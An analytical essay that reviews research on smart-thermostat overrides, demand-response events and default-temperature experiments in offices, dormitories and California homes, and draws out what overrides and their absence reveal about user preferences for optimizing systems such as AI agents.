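# What thermostat override data teaches about AI systems that optimize on users' behalf

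## How utilities and thermostats set temperatures, and what an override records

Like any thermostat, a smart thermostat switches heating or cooling on and off to keep a home near a chosen temperature, called the setpoint. Because it is connected to the internet, someone outside the home can also change the setpoint, and the thermostat sends back a record of how the people inside respond. On hot afternoons, when many air conditioners run at once and power is short, electric utilities pay households to accept a warmer setpoint for a few hours. Some people leave the new setpoint alone, and others override it. An override is a person's manual change to a setpoint that a schedule, an algorithm or a utility had put in place.

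Thermostats are a simple example of an optimizing assistant, meaning any automated system that chooses actions for a user according to some objective. An AI agent that books travel or answers mail is another. The record of thermostat use is long, covers millions of homes, and includes the time of every disagreement. It bears on what any such system should learn when users overrule it, and what it should learn when they leave it alone.

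### Setpoints, schedules and holds

A schedule is a list of setpoints that someone programmes in advance for given hours and days, such as 78°F from noon and 74°F from ten at night. A setback is the number of degrees by which a person or a programme moves the setpoint to save energy, up in summer and down in winter.

When someone changes the temperature while a schedule is running, the thermostat keeps the new setting for a period that manufacturers call a hold. Honeywell Home's *What is temporary hold?* defines a temporary hold as one that lasts until the next scheduled change. A permanent hold keeps the new temperature indefinitely and suspends the schedule. Sensi thermostats also return to the schedule at its next entry, but never in under two hours, according to Sensi's *Why doesn’t my thermostat go back to the schedule?*.

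How long an override lasts depends on the device as well as the person, so anyone who reads override data needs to know these rules. A person who sets 75°F at half past five and then forgets about it will appear in the log as wanting 75°F until ten o'clock, because that is when the schedule's next entry begins.

### One event, from enrolment to rebound

Utilities change thermostat setpoints as part of demand response. FERC's *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025), the yearly staff report of the US federal energy regulator, defines demand response as a change from normal electricity use in response to changing prices, or to payments meant to reduce use when wholesale power is expensive or the grid's reliability is at risk. A demand response event is a single period of this kind, usually a few hours long.

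*Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover* (Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty, 2026) traces utilities' control of customers' air conditioners to the 1970s, when utilities fitted the machines with one-way switches that shut them off for part of each hour. Smart thermostats, which arrived in the mid-2000s, were cheaper for utilities and less disruptive for customers. They also let customers override the utility's settings, so the utility could no longer be sure how much demand would fall.

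The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a public utility in California, runs the programme that Liddell and colleagues evaluated. A household with central air conditioning and a suitable thermostat receives up to $50 for joining and, on the standard plan, $25 at the end of each summer. In return it accepts at most fifteen events between June and September, each lasting up to four hours. If SMUD used all sixty hours, the $25 would come to about 42 cents an hour. Other utilities pay similar sums. In March 2026, for example, the City of Austin's *Austin Energy’s Power Partner Thermostat program boosts enrollment incentives* (2026) announced $75 for joining and $30 a year.

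Many programmes pre-cool homes before an event. If a household's schedule holds 78°F in the afternoon and an event runs from four to seven, the thermostat may aim for 77°F or lower for up to an hour beforehand, so that the house is cooler when the event starts. Utilities' evaluators have often claimed that this keeps people comfortable and reduces overrides, but Bourg, Godinez and colleagues doubt it in *Beyond Automation*. They tested thermostat control in 63 Californian homes between 2023 and 2025 and found slightly more overrides on days with pre-cooling than on days without. Participants told interviewers that they felt the heat more when it followed a cool period. The sample is small, as Bourg and colleagues stress, and the result shows little more than the need for a proper trial.

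At four o'clock the setpoint goes up to 81°F. (In Sacramento the thermostat's manufacturer chooses the size of the shift; Southern California Edison's *Smart Energy Program* allows up to four degrees.) The air conditioner stops because the house is now well below its target, and most of the saving comes while it is off. Once the house warms to 81°F, the air conditioner restarts to hold it there. Some people get too hot and restore the old setting, and their air conditioners run hard until the house has cooled. In SMUD's ordinary four-hour events of 2024, the average saving per home was 1.32 kilowatts in the best hour and 0.34 in the worst.

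In Sacramento, customers can override at any moment. How many people do so depends a good deal on the programme. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) cites a Massachusetts pilot in which up to 30% of participants overrode or opted out of an eight-hour event, compared with 10% for a three-hour event. Not every utility lets customers override throughout an event. KLIF's *Could Your Utility Program Temporarily Seize Control Of Your Smart Thermostat?* (2026) reported that a Colorado woman could not set her thermostat below 79°F.

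At seven the setpoint drops back to 78°F and the air conditioner runs to cool the house back down. Engineers call this the rebound, or snapback. If every home does this at once, the utility may have replaced one peak with another. *Large-Scale Demonstration of Precise Demand Response Provided by Residential Heating Systems* (2018) reports the same effect in winter. Releasing all the heating systems together raised demand to 64.8 kilowatts, while releasing them one after another kept it below 32.6.

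### Whose optimum

The occupant, the device maker and the utility all have a stake in that afternoon, and they would not choose the same temperature.

SMUD's evaluation counted wholesale power purchases, lost or gained revenue from customers, and yearly payments to participants. By that measure, the utility lost money on each participant. The programme pays for itself only if it qualifies as capacity, the reserve of supply or savings that a utility must line up in advance, and costs less than the market price of capacity. Capacity rules credit only the hour with the smallest savings in a four-hour period, so an override in that hour hurts the utility more than one at the start.

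To raise that lowest hour, SMUD began staggering its events so that some homes started later than others. In the four-hour events of 2024, staggering raised the reduction in the lowest hour from 0.34 to 0.48 kilowatts per home, but lowered the average reduction over the whole event from 0.70 to 0.54. The staggered event therefore rates better under the capacity rule even though it cuts demand less overall. Liddell and colleagues point out that the need for a flat profile comes from technological systems such as planning software rather than from the electric grid. This kind of optimum is system-defined, meaning that it scores best on an objective the designer or operator chose, and here that objective came largely from an accounting convention.

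The device maker sells thermostats to households and, as Bourg and colleagues describe, charges outside companies a subscription and a per-device fee for access to the controls. Its software therefore has to cut demand without making people so uncomfortable that they leave. Renew Home, a company that came out of Google and runs the energy services of Google's Nest thermostats, has taken this furthest. One of its managers said in a March 2026 webinar that the goal was for the adjustments "to really be imperceptible" (St. John, *As utility costs rise, can 'background' smart thermostats offer relief?*). Occupants will rarely override an adjustment they don't notice, whether or not they would have agreed to it.

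Occupants have heat, money and inconvenience to consider, and programmes attach different consequences to an override. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025) notes that in some programmes, people who override forfeit their incentive. Southern California Edison warns that overriding "could affect your ongoing enrollment status". SMUD offers a plan that adds 50 cents per kilowatt-hour during events in exchange for a small discount the rest of the summer. When people have a reason not to override, an override is stronger evidence that they were uncomfortable, and the lack of one is weaker evidence that they were comfortable.

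Engineers have started to use override counts to evaluate energy controllers. *CityLearn v2* (2024), a simulator for energy control in groups of buildings, includes a study of ten homes that scores a controller on cost, consumption, daily peak and discomfort, with discomfort measured by the number of overrides. This is a sensible proxy because discomfort is hard to observe, but in real homes an empty house would be scored as comfortable because nobody is there to override the thermostat.

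### The size of these programmes in 2026

FERC counted 10.6 million customers in retail demand-response programmes in 2023. This figure includes both homes and businesses, and all types of equipment. The best estimate for thermostats alone is about four million US households, from *One in five homes with a smart thermostat are now enrolled* by the market-research firm Parks Associates. Individual programmes are much smaller. SMUD's passed 30,000 participants in early 2026, and Salt River Project, a utility in Arizona, has about 75,000.

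Thermostat companies' own daily adjustments now appear to reach more homes than utility events do. St. John reported in April 2026 that about five million customers had signed up for Energy Shift, in which Renew Home nudges the setpoint to avoid expensive or dirty power. According to Renew Home's slides, each nudge is half a degree to two degrees and lasts one or two hours. Renew Home's *Energy Shift Capacity* (2025) analysed 25 million nudges across 4.1 million households in the summer of 2025 and found that they saved 0.82 kilowatts per thermostat in the first hour, compared with 1.04 for a traditional event. The company has since renamed itself Everyday Electric and says it coordinates more than six gigawatts across thermostats, cars, solar panels and batteries (Everyday Electric, 2026). Its competitor ecobee has begun to let grid operators reduce demand in every home that uses its eco+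 feature (ecobee, 2026).

Enrolment figures are only rough evidence of what people want. About 80% of Renew Home's customers opt in while first setting up the device, its chief executive told Latitude Media's *An alternative vision of residential flexibility for data centers* in July 2026. They agree to let the company control the thermostat rather than to a particular programme, so their consent also covers later buyers of the flexibility, including data centres. Non-enrolment is just as hard to interpret, since 54% of non-participants either had not heard of such programmes or thought their utility had none, according to a finding reported by Utility Dive.

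### 78, 81, 75

The household with the 78°F schedule illustrates three kinds of evidence. The schedule is a stated preference, something a person says or programmes in advance. Enrolment and the slider setting on ecobee thermostats are also stated preferences. The slider sets how many degrees of pre-cooling and setback the user permits, and nearly half of the participants in *Unmasking the Role of Remote Sensors in Comfort, Energy and Demand Response* (2024) allowed four degrees of pre-cooling and two of setback. The utility moves the household's setpoint to 81°F, and at half past five somebody changes it to 75°F.

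Economists would call that press a revealed preference, an action from which an observer infers what the person wants. The inference is hard to make here. If the household wanted 78°F and objected only to the event, pressing 78°F would have been enough, yet people in Bourg and colleagues' test also tended to overshoot, by about a degree past their old setpoint. Perhaps the person is hot and believes, wrongly for an ordinary air conditioner, that a lower number cools the house faster. Perhaps someone else programmed the schedule. Or perhaps nobody ever liked 78°F, and somebody entered it in May to save money. A learning thermostat should discard the override by morning if the person only wanted faster cooling, but if nobody liked 78°F, it should lower the schedule, which will raise the household's bills all summer. Even the setpoint before the event may mislead, since *Data-driven Identification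 of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* warns that people in winter may turn up the heating before an event they expect, so that the setback bothers them less.

Silence here means that no override or opt-out occurred, for any of many possible reasons. Bourg and colleagues sorted thermostats by what each had reported after an event. "No response" generally meant that the device had lost its Wi-Fi connection, so the setpoint had never changed. "Rejected" could mean that the thermostat was off or, in one of the two brands, probably that somebody had set a permanent hold. A "partial opt-out" is an override in the sense used here, although utilities often use "opt-out" both for reversing one adjustment and for leaving a programme. Even a partial opt-out could come from a smart-home system rather than a person. "Completed" covers households that were content at 81°F, households that were out,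 and households that never saw the notice. None of the interviewed users of one brand recalled seeing any notices. Utilities also remove customers who override often, which makes the remaining customers look more content than the original group was.

For one event in 2025, SMUD used such histories to sort homes by how long their savings had lasted before. A home that had saved for two hours but not for a third got a two-hour event. The savings may have stopped because someone overrode the setting, or because the attic leaks and the air conditioner came back on by itself. The difference doesn't matter for the utility's purpose, but a system meant to serve the household would have to tell the two cases apart, because someone objected only in the first.

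## Default temperatures in offices and dormitories

A utility event lasts a few hours, but the managers of an office building or dormitory can shift temperatures for a whole season by changing the default, the setting that holds if the person in the room does nothing. Because they run many similar rooms, they can also lower the default in some at random and leave the rest unchanged. The unchanged rooms then give an estimate of what people would have chosen without the change, which the log of a single home can't provide.

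### One degree and two degrees at the OECD

*Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees* (Brown, Johnstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. During the winter heating season, the researchers changed the default on thermostats in an office building of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation based in Paris, and recorded the settings employees chose over six weeks. For each 1°C reduction in the default, the chosen setting fell by 0.38°C on average.

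That average probably hides two groups, people who left the thermostat alone and people who turned it back up. The experiment's most quoted result, that a 1°C cut in the default lowered chosen settings more than a 2°C cut did, supports this. If everyone who changes the thermostat restores the old temperature, the average fall is the size of the cut multiplied by the share of offices that leave it alone. If 40% of offices leave a 1°C cut alone, the average falls by 0.4°C, and a 2°C cut produces a smaller fall only if fewer than 20% leave it alone. On this assumption, more than half of the offices that would have accepted a 1°C cut must have overridden the 2°C cut.

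Sunstein and Reisch (2013), in *Automatically Green*, suggested that most employees did not care enough about a one-degree drop to get up and change the setting, but that a two-degree drop made enough of them cold to do so. They drew the general lesson that people who set defaults have more room for small changes than for large ones. This reading is plausible, though it infers motives from thermostat settings.

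Employees who had adjusted their thermostats more before the experiment were less influenced by the new default. They had probably already worked out what temperature they wanted and how to get it, so another adjustment took little effort. Brown's team sorted people by what they did before the change, which avoids the circularity of defining a "frequent adjuster" as someone who rejected the new default.

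The thermostats also had a maximum setting, which complicates the estimate. If the maximum is 23°C, an employee who wants 25°C is recorded as choosing 23°C. When every office has the same maximum, it hides differences between offices and makes the default's effect look smaller than it is. The effect looks larger if the maximum is lowered along with the default, because some settings then fall without anyone accepting the new default. Brown and colleagues used censored regression, which treats a setting at the limit as a bound on what the person wanted rather than the exact temperature. They attributed 65% of the effect, or about 0.25°C of the 0.38°C, to occupants' behaviour. The rest presumably came from the limit. The behavioural share is only just statistically significant by the usual test (p = 0.044).

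### 566 rooms in Delaware

*Nudgeable, to a Degree* (Nelson-Poteet, 2025) reports a larger experiment in 566 dormitory rooms, most of them doubles, at the University of Delaware in autumn 2024. The system heated a room that fell below 72°F and cooled one that rose above 75°F. Students could move both limits together by up to 3°F in either direction.

In early October the university's facilities staff set every room's adjustment to zero. They made no further changes to rooms in the control group. In two "abrupt" groups they moved the adjustment to −3 in the first week, so heating started only below 69°F. In two "gradual" groups they kept it at zero for the first week, then lowered it by one degree a week until it reached −3 in the fourth. In all four of these groups they also restored the default at about six in the morning, either every weekday or only on Tuesdays and Thursdays, which erased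 any changes students had made since the last reset. The university's ethics board had approved the experiment, and the students learned of it only afterwards.

| Group | Default (°F) | Average adjustment, week 1 | Average adjustment, week 4 | Manual changes per room, weeks 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0, set once | −1.44 | −1.71 | 2.00 |
| Gradual, two resets a week | 0 falling to −3 | −1.01 | −2.86 | 3.06 |
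| Gradual, daily resets | 0 falling to −3 | −0.41 | −2.91 | 4.38 |
| Abrupt, two resets a week | −3 | −2.83 | −2.91 | 2.25 |
| Abrupt, daily resets | −3 | −2.86 | −2.84 | 3.84 |

By the fourth week all four treated groups were close to −3, between 1.1 and 1.2°F below the control rooms. Nelson-Poteet reports effects of 0.98 to 1.47°F for that week, using a difference-in-differences method that subtracts any gap between the groups in the first few days. The range is wide almost entirely because of that subtraction, since the gradual group with daily resets happened to start warmer than the others. Two weeks after the resets stopped, more than three quarters of the treated rooms were still at −3 for the whole week.

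These results are harder to interpret because students in the control rooms also chose cooler settings, averaging −1.7, without being pushed to. The −3 default moved students in a direction many of them already wanted, though further than most would have gone. In the gradual groups, staff kept resetting thermostats to zero during the first week after students lowered them, so these rooms stayed 0.6 to 0.75°F warmer than the control rooms by Nelson-Poteet's estimates. Students with daily resets changed their thermostats twice as often that week as students in the control group, but still ended up with the warmer setting. Their changes dropped from 1.65 per room in the first week to 0.43 in the fourth, perhaps because the default had come down to where they wanted it or because they had given up.

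Sunstein and Reisch propose finding out which default people prefer by trying each one and comparing how many people leave it. On that test, −3 does very well. About 76% of control rooms left zero at some point in the four weeks, while about 36% of the abrupt rooms left −3. But −3 was the lowest setting the thermostat allowed, so a student who wanted a colder room could not leave the default for a lower setting. About 65% of all hourly readings were at that limit and fewer than 1% were at the upper one, and Nelson-Poteet thinks some rooms would likely have gone lower.

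The students also put up with less cold than the settings imply, because the abrupt defaults lowered room temperatures by only a little over half a degree Fahrenheit. Most rooms stopped getting colder at around 71°F, whatever the thermostat allowed. And because both limits moved together, a lower setting sometimes switched on the air conditioning in a mild room, so the energy saved in the autumn is unclear. In February 2025 staff tried a wider band, with heating below 69°F and cooling above 75°F. This cut the energy use of the rooms' heating and cooling units by 28%, and weekly resets to the default saved another 9%. This comparison is rougher than the autumn one because staff assigned mostly whole buildings rather than rooms. If it is right, most of the saving came from the limits the university chose, and much less from the students' tendency to stay at a default.

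### Students who thought they had no control

After the autumn experiment, 235 of the 1,147 students in these buildings completed a survey. Their answers included several reasons for silence that had little to do with comfort.

About 24% did not know how to adjust the thermostat in their own room. Nelson-Poteet notes that this matches the 24% of control rooms that never left zero. The match may be a coincidence, because only one person in a double room needs to know how. If roommates' knowledge were independent, neither would know in only about 6% of doubles.

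A larger number knew about the thermostat but doubted that it worked. About 27% believed it wasn't working correctly, and another 45% were unsure. Staff inspected every room and found no broken thermostats. One student in an earlier pilot, who had tried the thermostat once, wrote that "it didn't work, so I never did so again."

The experiment may have encouraged this belief, since a student who turns the thermostat down at night and finds it back at the old setting the next morning has some reason to think it is faulty. In the gradual group with daily resets, where students resisted the default most, 18 of 45 respondents said their thermostat did not work correctly, compared with 13 of 62 in the control group. These are small numbers, and the abrupt group with daily resets differed much less from the control group. Still, people can learn that overriding is pointless if a system keeps undoing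 their changes. The system's operator would then see fewer overrides and might conclude that people had come to like the setting.

Students who understood the thermostat had other reasons to leave it alone. When asked what affected the decision besides their own comfort, 156 named other people's comfort, 86 the effort and 48 the environment. More than four in five said they would adjust the temperature more often if it were easier, for instance through a phone app. Sharing a room seems to have mattered less in the OECD offices. An earlier working paper of the same title reported no evidence that people in shared offices chose differently from people with their own office.

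Forgetfulness explains little. If students had simply forgotten about their thermostats, many should have changed the setting once the survey reminded them. Only 43 of the 156 rooms that could be checked had a manual change afterwards, and the average delay was nearly two days.

People who dislike a temperature can also complain without overriding the thermostat. During an earlier pilot in warm weather, students sent the facilities department so many complaints that staff abandoned the pilot after a week. Thermostat records alone would not have shown why it ended.

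### Choosing a temperature for an imaginary room

Defaults seem to have much less effect when the thermostat is imaginary. Ostrovksy, Szollosi and Szanto, in *Nudges for People Who Think*, gave participants a hypothetical thermostat with a default anywhere from 14°C to 32°C, and found no systematic relation between the default and the temperature people chose. Participants said they were thinking about comfort and cost, and many suspected the default was there to trick them, especially when it was extreme. In a second experiment, giving a reason for the default changed choices only slightly and did not remove the suspicion.

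Szántó, Szüle and Gáspár (2025), in *How to promote energy-saving attitudes with nudges*, found similar results among Hungarian students. Szántó worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent. According to Corvinus University of Budapest's *Why information matters more than temperature rules* (2025), the researchers asked 266 students what temperature they would set at home in the coming weeks. Telling students to assume a default of 18°C made no meaningful difference. A short note on international health advice about indoor temperatures lowered the average choice from 21.5 to 20.5°C. Students who got both the note and the default chose a higher temperature than those who got only the note, and the researchers suspect the first group felt steered.

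Defaults may still affect temperature settings in real buildings, even if they don't in surveys. An imaginary thermostat takes almost no effort to change, nobody can fail to find it or believe it is broken, and there is no roommate to consider. A default can then work only by suggesting a sensible temperature, and people seem not to follow the suggestion. In Delaware, just over half of the respondents agreed that they saw the default as the recommended temperature, yet their rooms averaged 3.3 manual changes, against 3.7 for those who didn't agree. If defaults do change settings in real buildings but not in surveys, the most likely explanation is that people leave the setting alone mostly because changing it takes effort, they don't know they can change it, or they defer to others, so an unchanged setting is poor evidence that they agree with it.

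### Large changes and small ones

In the abrupt Delaware groups, the default dropped by 3°F at once (about 1.7°C, close to the larger OECD cut), and roughly 80% of those rooms stayed at −3 for the whole first week. By the fourth week, there was no visible difference between rooms lowered gradually and rooms lowered at once. The OECD result has encouraged the idea that people fail to notice a small change in the default and reject a large one, but the Delaware data don't fit the claim about large changes very well.

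The two results are compatible if people respond to how far the default ends up from the temperature they want, rather than how far it moves. The OECD employees seem to have found two degrees less heat too cold, while the Delaware students had already been drifting towards cooler rooms, and their rooms barely cooled. Heatherly, Baker and Canfield (2023), in *Don't touch that dial*, varied this distance directly. They asked 500 Americans for their usual range of winter settings, then showed them a notification from a hypothetical smart thermostat. On a five-point scale, willingness to accept the new temperature averaged 3.67 when it was within the person's range and 3.19 when it was two degrees below that range.

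People may also reject a setting because they resent the interference, which psychologists call reactance. Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges That Fail*, considers it rare and puts more weight on strong prior preferences. Nelson-Poteet concludes that the Delaware students showed less reactance than Heatherly's participants, but the scores compared, 3.34 and 2.47 for perceived threat to freedom, come from scales that run in opposite directions. On Heatherly's scale, where a higher number means a greater threat, the Delaware score becomes 2.66, slightly higher than 2.47. The questions also differed somewhat, so the safest conclusion is that both groups felt a mild threat.

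Some people keep a default even when most others reject it. Sunstein and Reisch describe a British savings plan that started employees at a contribution of 12% of their pre-tax pay. After a year, about 60% had moved to a lower rate and 25% were still at 12%. Those who stayed tended to have lower incomes. If thermostats work the same way, the people who stay at an extreme setting may be those least able to deal with it, and counting only overrides would miss them.

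Neither the OECD settings nor the Delaware ones show that small changes go unnoticed. According to Nelson-Poteet, the OECD researchers suggested that people feel no difference within a certain range of temperatures. Sunstein and Reisch suppose instead that a one-degree change left the office slightly colder than employees liked, but not by enough to be worth adjusting the thermostat. Both explanations predict the same settings, so the settings can't show whether the building saved energy with no loss of comfort or by making many people a little less comfortable all winter.

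### Whether going unnoticed is a merit

Renew Home's wish to make adjustments that customers can't perceive is reasonable if people feel no difference, and the way to find out is to ask them. BehaviourWorks Australia's *New insights could transform how we think about energy-efficient buildings* describes trials at Monash University in 2021 that let indoor temperatures vary more widely and asked people how they felt. The researchers observed only minute differences in comfort. This is better evidence that the change was harmless than a low override rate would have been, because asking people also covers those who would never have touched a thermostat.

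In Delaware, many students did not notice the experiment, and some of them minded it once they knew. Half of the respondents in treated rooms guessed that their room had been part of it, but so did 35% of those in control rooms. While 34% felt positive about the study, 19% felt negative and the rest were neutral. About a quarter said it had affected them badly. Students also differed in their willingness to take part for another semester, which thermostat settings alone would not have revealed. When Nelson-Poteet asked, 32% said they would do it for $5, and 31% turned down $25.

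Decision Science News, a blog on research into decision-making, argues that a default intrudes on people's autonomy if it works because they don't know they have a choice or because changing it is too burdensome, but not if they recognise it as a recommendation and are free to judge it. By that standard the Delaware default was partly objectionable even if every room was comfortable, since some students stayed with it because they believed they had no working thermostat.

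People may accept a temperature change even when it is not kept secret. Somasundaram, Koch and Lim (2023), in *Raising the AC temperature in the tropics*, asked people to raise their own air-conditioning temperature, either by 1°C in each of two periods or by 2°C in the second. The gradual group kept higher temperatures during and after the trial, even though everyone knew about the increases. However, that group also started a period earlier, so it had longer to get used to the heat. Heatherly's participants accepted a temperature outside their range about as readily as one inside it if the notification included a line about the weather. Their average willingness to accept the temperature outside their range was 3.46 with that line and 2.82 without it. The statistical evidence for this interaction is weak, and participants did not actually experience the cold.

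The blog recommends setting a default to what most people actively choose when there isn't one. A university following this advice could start with the control rooms where students used their thermostats. By the fourth week, those rooms averaged two degrees below the original setting. The university would also have to tell students that the thermostats work.

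## Schedules and later overrides in California homes

In Delaware the university chose the temperature and students could change it, whereas a household that programmes its own thermostat overrides its own plan. In two California experiments, several hundred households received thermostats that were easy to schedule and override. They used about as much energy as households without one. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) attribute this largely to the overrides.

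### A coin flip for a free thermostat

In 2012 and early 2013, recruiters approached people at malls, markets and festivals, first around San Francisco and Sacramento and then around Fresno and Bakersfield. They offered homeowners with a smartphone and central air conditioning an even chance of a free, professionally installed Honeywell thermostat. Opower, which sells energy software to utilities, designed the thermostat's app, and the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) read the meters. 1,385 households took part, and the sign-up website randomly assigned half of them to be offered the thermostat.

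About 73% of the households offered the thermostat ended up with it, 19% declined it, and installation failed in 8%. People who accept may differ from people who decline, so Brandon and colleagues compared the energy use of everyone who got the offer with that of everyone who didn't. They then scaled up the difference to account for households that were offered a thermostat but didn't end up with one. The simplest way to do this is to divide the difference by 0.73. The full calculation also adjusts for weather and each household's earlier consumption.

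Over 18 months of meter readings, the thermostat lowered electricity use by 0.09% and raised gas use by 1.70%, according to the November 2024 revision of the paper. Neither figure differs significantly from zero. The engineering forecasts that utilities use to justify spending on such devices implied savings of 1.3% and 4.0% for these homes. (A summary of the 2022 version by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute mentions estimated increases of up to 2.3% and 4.2%, so the exact numbers depend on the statistical model.)

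The gas result is the stronger of the two because its margin of error, from roughly a 2% saving to a 6% increase, excludes the forecast. The range for electricity is from about a 4% saving to a 4% increase, so the forecast saving of 1.3% remains possible. Brandon and colleagues write that their most detailed model also rejects the electricity forecast, but the standard error they report is too large to support that claim.

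The most naive engineering studies simulate a house whose thermostat follows an ideal schedule and compare it with a house that stays at one temperature all day. This overstates the savings for two reasons, because real people depart from schedules and many owners of old thermostats turn the heating down by hand. Manufacturers still advertise the savings of users who follow the schedule. Resideo's *Honeywell Home Thermostat Users Who Use Scheduling Feature Consistently Can Save* reports average savings of 22% on heating and 17% on cooling for people who consistently follow the recommended schedule, based on the company's own analysis in December 2024.

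On the 18 days when PG&E asked customers to conserve, Californian households with the new thermostat did save, using 4.0% less electricity than the control group. Alerts from the state's grid operator had no detectable effect, even when local media reported them, and Brandon and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also tested the data by hour, weekday, temperature, humidity and price, and with so many tests a few savings would appear by chance. On PG&E's alert days, the hourly estimates suggest that people cut back before the critical afternoon hours began and raised their use again before those hours ended.

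Evidence from Michigan makes a real response more plausible. *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (2026) uses ecobee records to study an emergency request to save energy. Brandon and colleagues cite an earlier version as finding that smart-thermostat users conserved more after a state governor repeated such a request. The Michigan paper acknowledges that people who volunteer their thermostat data may be unusually public-spirited.

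### Schedules stricter than the official advice

To find out why the thermostats saved so little, Brandon and colleagues analyzed a log of almost four million events from 372 of the homes. The average household had 3.7 scheduled setpoints a day and overrode them 1.7 times a day. The log did not label changes as scheduled or manual, so the researchers counted any change in the first three seconds of a minute as scheduled. About one in twenty manual changes would fall in that window by chance, so the method should misclassify few overrides.

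Most overrides set the temperature warmer in winter or cooler in summer, which uses more energy. Given the average temperatures, these changes seem less wasteful than they sound.

| | US Department of Energy's advice (°F) | Average scheduled setpoint (°F) | Average override (°F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 78 | 78.9 | 77.5 |
| Heating | 68 | 63.9 | 67.5 |

The schedules were on average stricter than the advice, partly because they included hours when people were asleep or out. When people overrode them, the temperatures they set averaged within half a degree of the recommendation. Households varied widely around these averages, but the average override alone gives little reason to call these people careless.

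The schedules were also only partly the households' own work. According to the recruiters' guide, which Brandon and colleagues reprint, applicants entered the times when they usually woke, left, returned and went to bed. The website then suggested temperatures based on the government's Energy Star programme, and anyone who asked for a warmer home in winter saw a message giving the extra cost. Applicants did this before they knew whether they would get a thermostat, and some may have done it at a shopping mall stall with a recruiter's help.

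This weakens one piece of evidence that households planned carefully. The median household had its first scheduled setpoint on the day of installation, and Brandon and colleagues take this as a sign that people programmed their thermostats quickly. But if the thermostat took its schedule from the sign-up page, a household that never thought about the schedule again would also have a setpoint on the first day. The guide dates from the second round of recruitment, though, and most of the log comes from the first, when the procedure may have been different.

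A few households had schedules that dropped to about 55°F every morning, which in effect turned the heating off, and overrode them at varying times in the afternoon or evening. Brandon and colleagues suggest that these people left home at a regular time but returned at varying times. According to the guide, 55°F was the app's default for an empty home in winter. The overrides fit a sensible routine in which the thermostat turns the heating down and the first person home turns it up, although they look like waste if the schedule is the standard.

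More recent data raise the same doubt about how much thought goes into a schedule. For *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, Méndez, Meier and colleagues studied 1,263 Californian ecobee thermostats from 2017 to 2025. Households in the largest group, 63.4% of the sample, used only the built-in Home, Sleep and Away schedules. The group's setpoints did not drift over the years and showed no detectable response to the pandemic, when many people's days changed completely. Méndez and colleagues infer that these households configured the thermostat only once. Group figures can hide changes in individual homes, but a schedule left unchanged through 2020 is probably a poor guide to what its owner wants today.

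Another 29.5% kept adding schedules of their own. Schedule names in the sample include "yoga", "shower" and "movie time" as well as "save power" and "flex alert", so people plan for comfort as well as thrift. Each extra schedule was associated with a heating setpoint about 0.6°F lower and a cooling setpoint about 0.6°F higher, but with no significant change in how long the equipment ran. The same gap between frugal settings and actual consumption appears in the older experiments. Méndez and colleagues had no randomly chosen control group, so they can't say what caused the gap in their data.

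### The households that kept to the plan

Brandon and colleagues also checked whether people who used the thermostat as engineers had assumed achieved the savings engineers had predicted. They ranked the Northern California households by how many setpoints they scheduled. Those above the median used 8% less gas than the control group, and the top tenth used 19% less. These figures are close to the savings manufacturers advertise. The researchers found no such savings in electricity, or among households that rarely overrode their schedules.

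This comparison is not causal, as Brandon and colleagues stress, because it selects households by what they did after getting the thermostat. People who programme many setpoints might have cut their gas use anyway. The number of setpoints is also a rough measure of thrift, since someone can schedule five warm periods a day.

The same analysis shows how misleading such comparisons can be. Brandon and colleagues could not classify 179 of the households that had received an offer, and 143 of these never had the thermostat installed. Yet this group used 0.177 therms more gas a day than the control group, while the diligent half used 0.112 less. The thermostat can't have caused most of that increase, because four in five of these homes didn't have one. If differences between households can produce a gap that large, they could also have produced the diligent half's saving.

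Overriding is only one possible explanation for the missing savings. The control households may already have been turning the heating down at night, which can't be checked because their ordinary thermostats kept no temperature log. Overrides may also use less energy than people assume. In *How Users Overriding Smart Thermostats Affects Energy Performance* (ASHRAE Journal, 2021), researcher Brent Huchuk said overrides had affected running time less than expected in a large set of smart-thermostat records, and that preventing them might not be an easy way to save energy.

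The experiments have other limits. The hardware dates from 2012, and newer thermostats can detect an empty house or adjust to the weather. About 95% of the log comes from Northern California, and the log covers only July 2012 to January 2013, while the meter readings continue to the end of 2013. More than nine in ten households paid a tiered tariff, in which the price rises with total consumption, so they had little of the incentive that time-varying prices give people to shift their use to another hour.

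### Temptation, new information or another person

Suppose a household programs its thermostat to keep the house cool on winter evenings, and at seven o'clock somebody turns up the heating. Let b be the value of a warmer evening and c its cost, which appears later on the gas bill. When the household set the schedule, it judged b to be smaller than c. At least three things could have happened since.

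The person may have given in to temptation. Economists call this present bias, meaning that people give less weight to a cost simply because it comes later. If the person counts only a fraction β of the cost c, they turn up the heating whenever the benefit b is greater than βc, even if b is smaller than c, and they may regret it when the bill comes.

The household may instead have learned something that raised b above c. For example, someone may have come home early or fallen ill, or the living room may have felt colder at 64°F than they expected from reading about it on a website. In that case, the override corrects the plan, and the household has no reason to regret it.

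Or the person who overrides the schedule may not be the one who wrote it. One member of the household may have set the schedule because they valued the warmth at less than c, and another may have overridden it because they valued the warmth at more than c or don't pay the bill, without either of them changing their mind.

The log would record the same override in all three cases. The title of an early draft of the Californian paper, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues' *Smart Tech, Dumb Humans* (2021), leaned towards the explanation least flattering to users. The revised paper suggests instead that many users simply wanted a more comfortable home. The evidence for temptation is that most overrides use more energy, the comfort comes at once and the bill weeks later, and an app removes the walk to the thermostat, which might have given people time to reconsider.

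*Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* examined about 1,400 ecobee homes with a single occupant and found that 57 to 58% of manual changes increased energy use. If temptation explained most of these changes, that share should be higher. Over half of all the changes followed an earlier manual change by the same person, so much of what looks like conflict with a schedule is someone trying to find the right temperature.

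Huchuk's records are also evidence against the idea that people override their thermostats out of a simple habit of giving in. He had hoped to predict overrides by finding thermostats that people repeatedly overrode under similar conditions, but the conditions varied widely and there were few examples for most thermostats. Someone who gave in every evening would have been easier to predict. Irregular overrides fit better with changing circumstances, though they could also come from passing whims.

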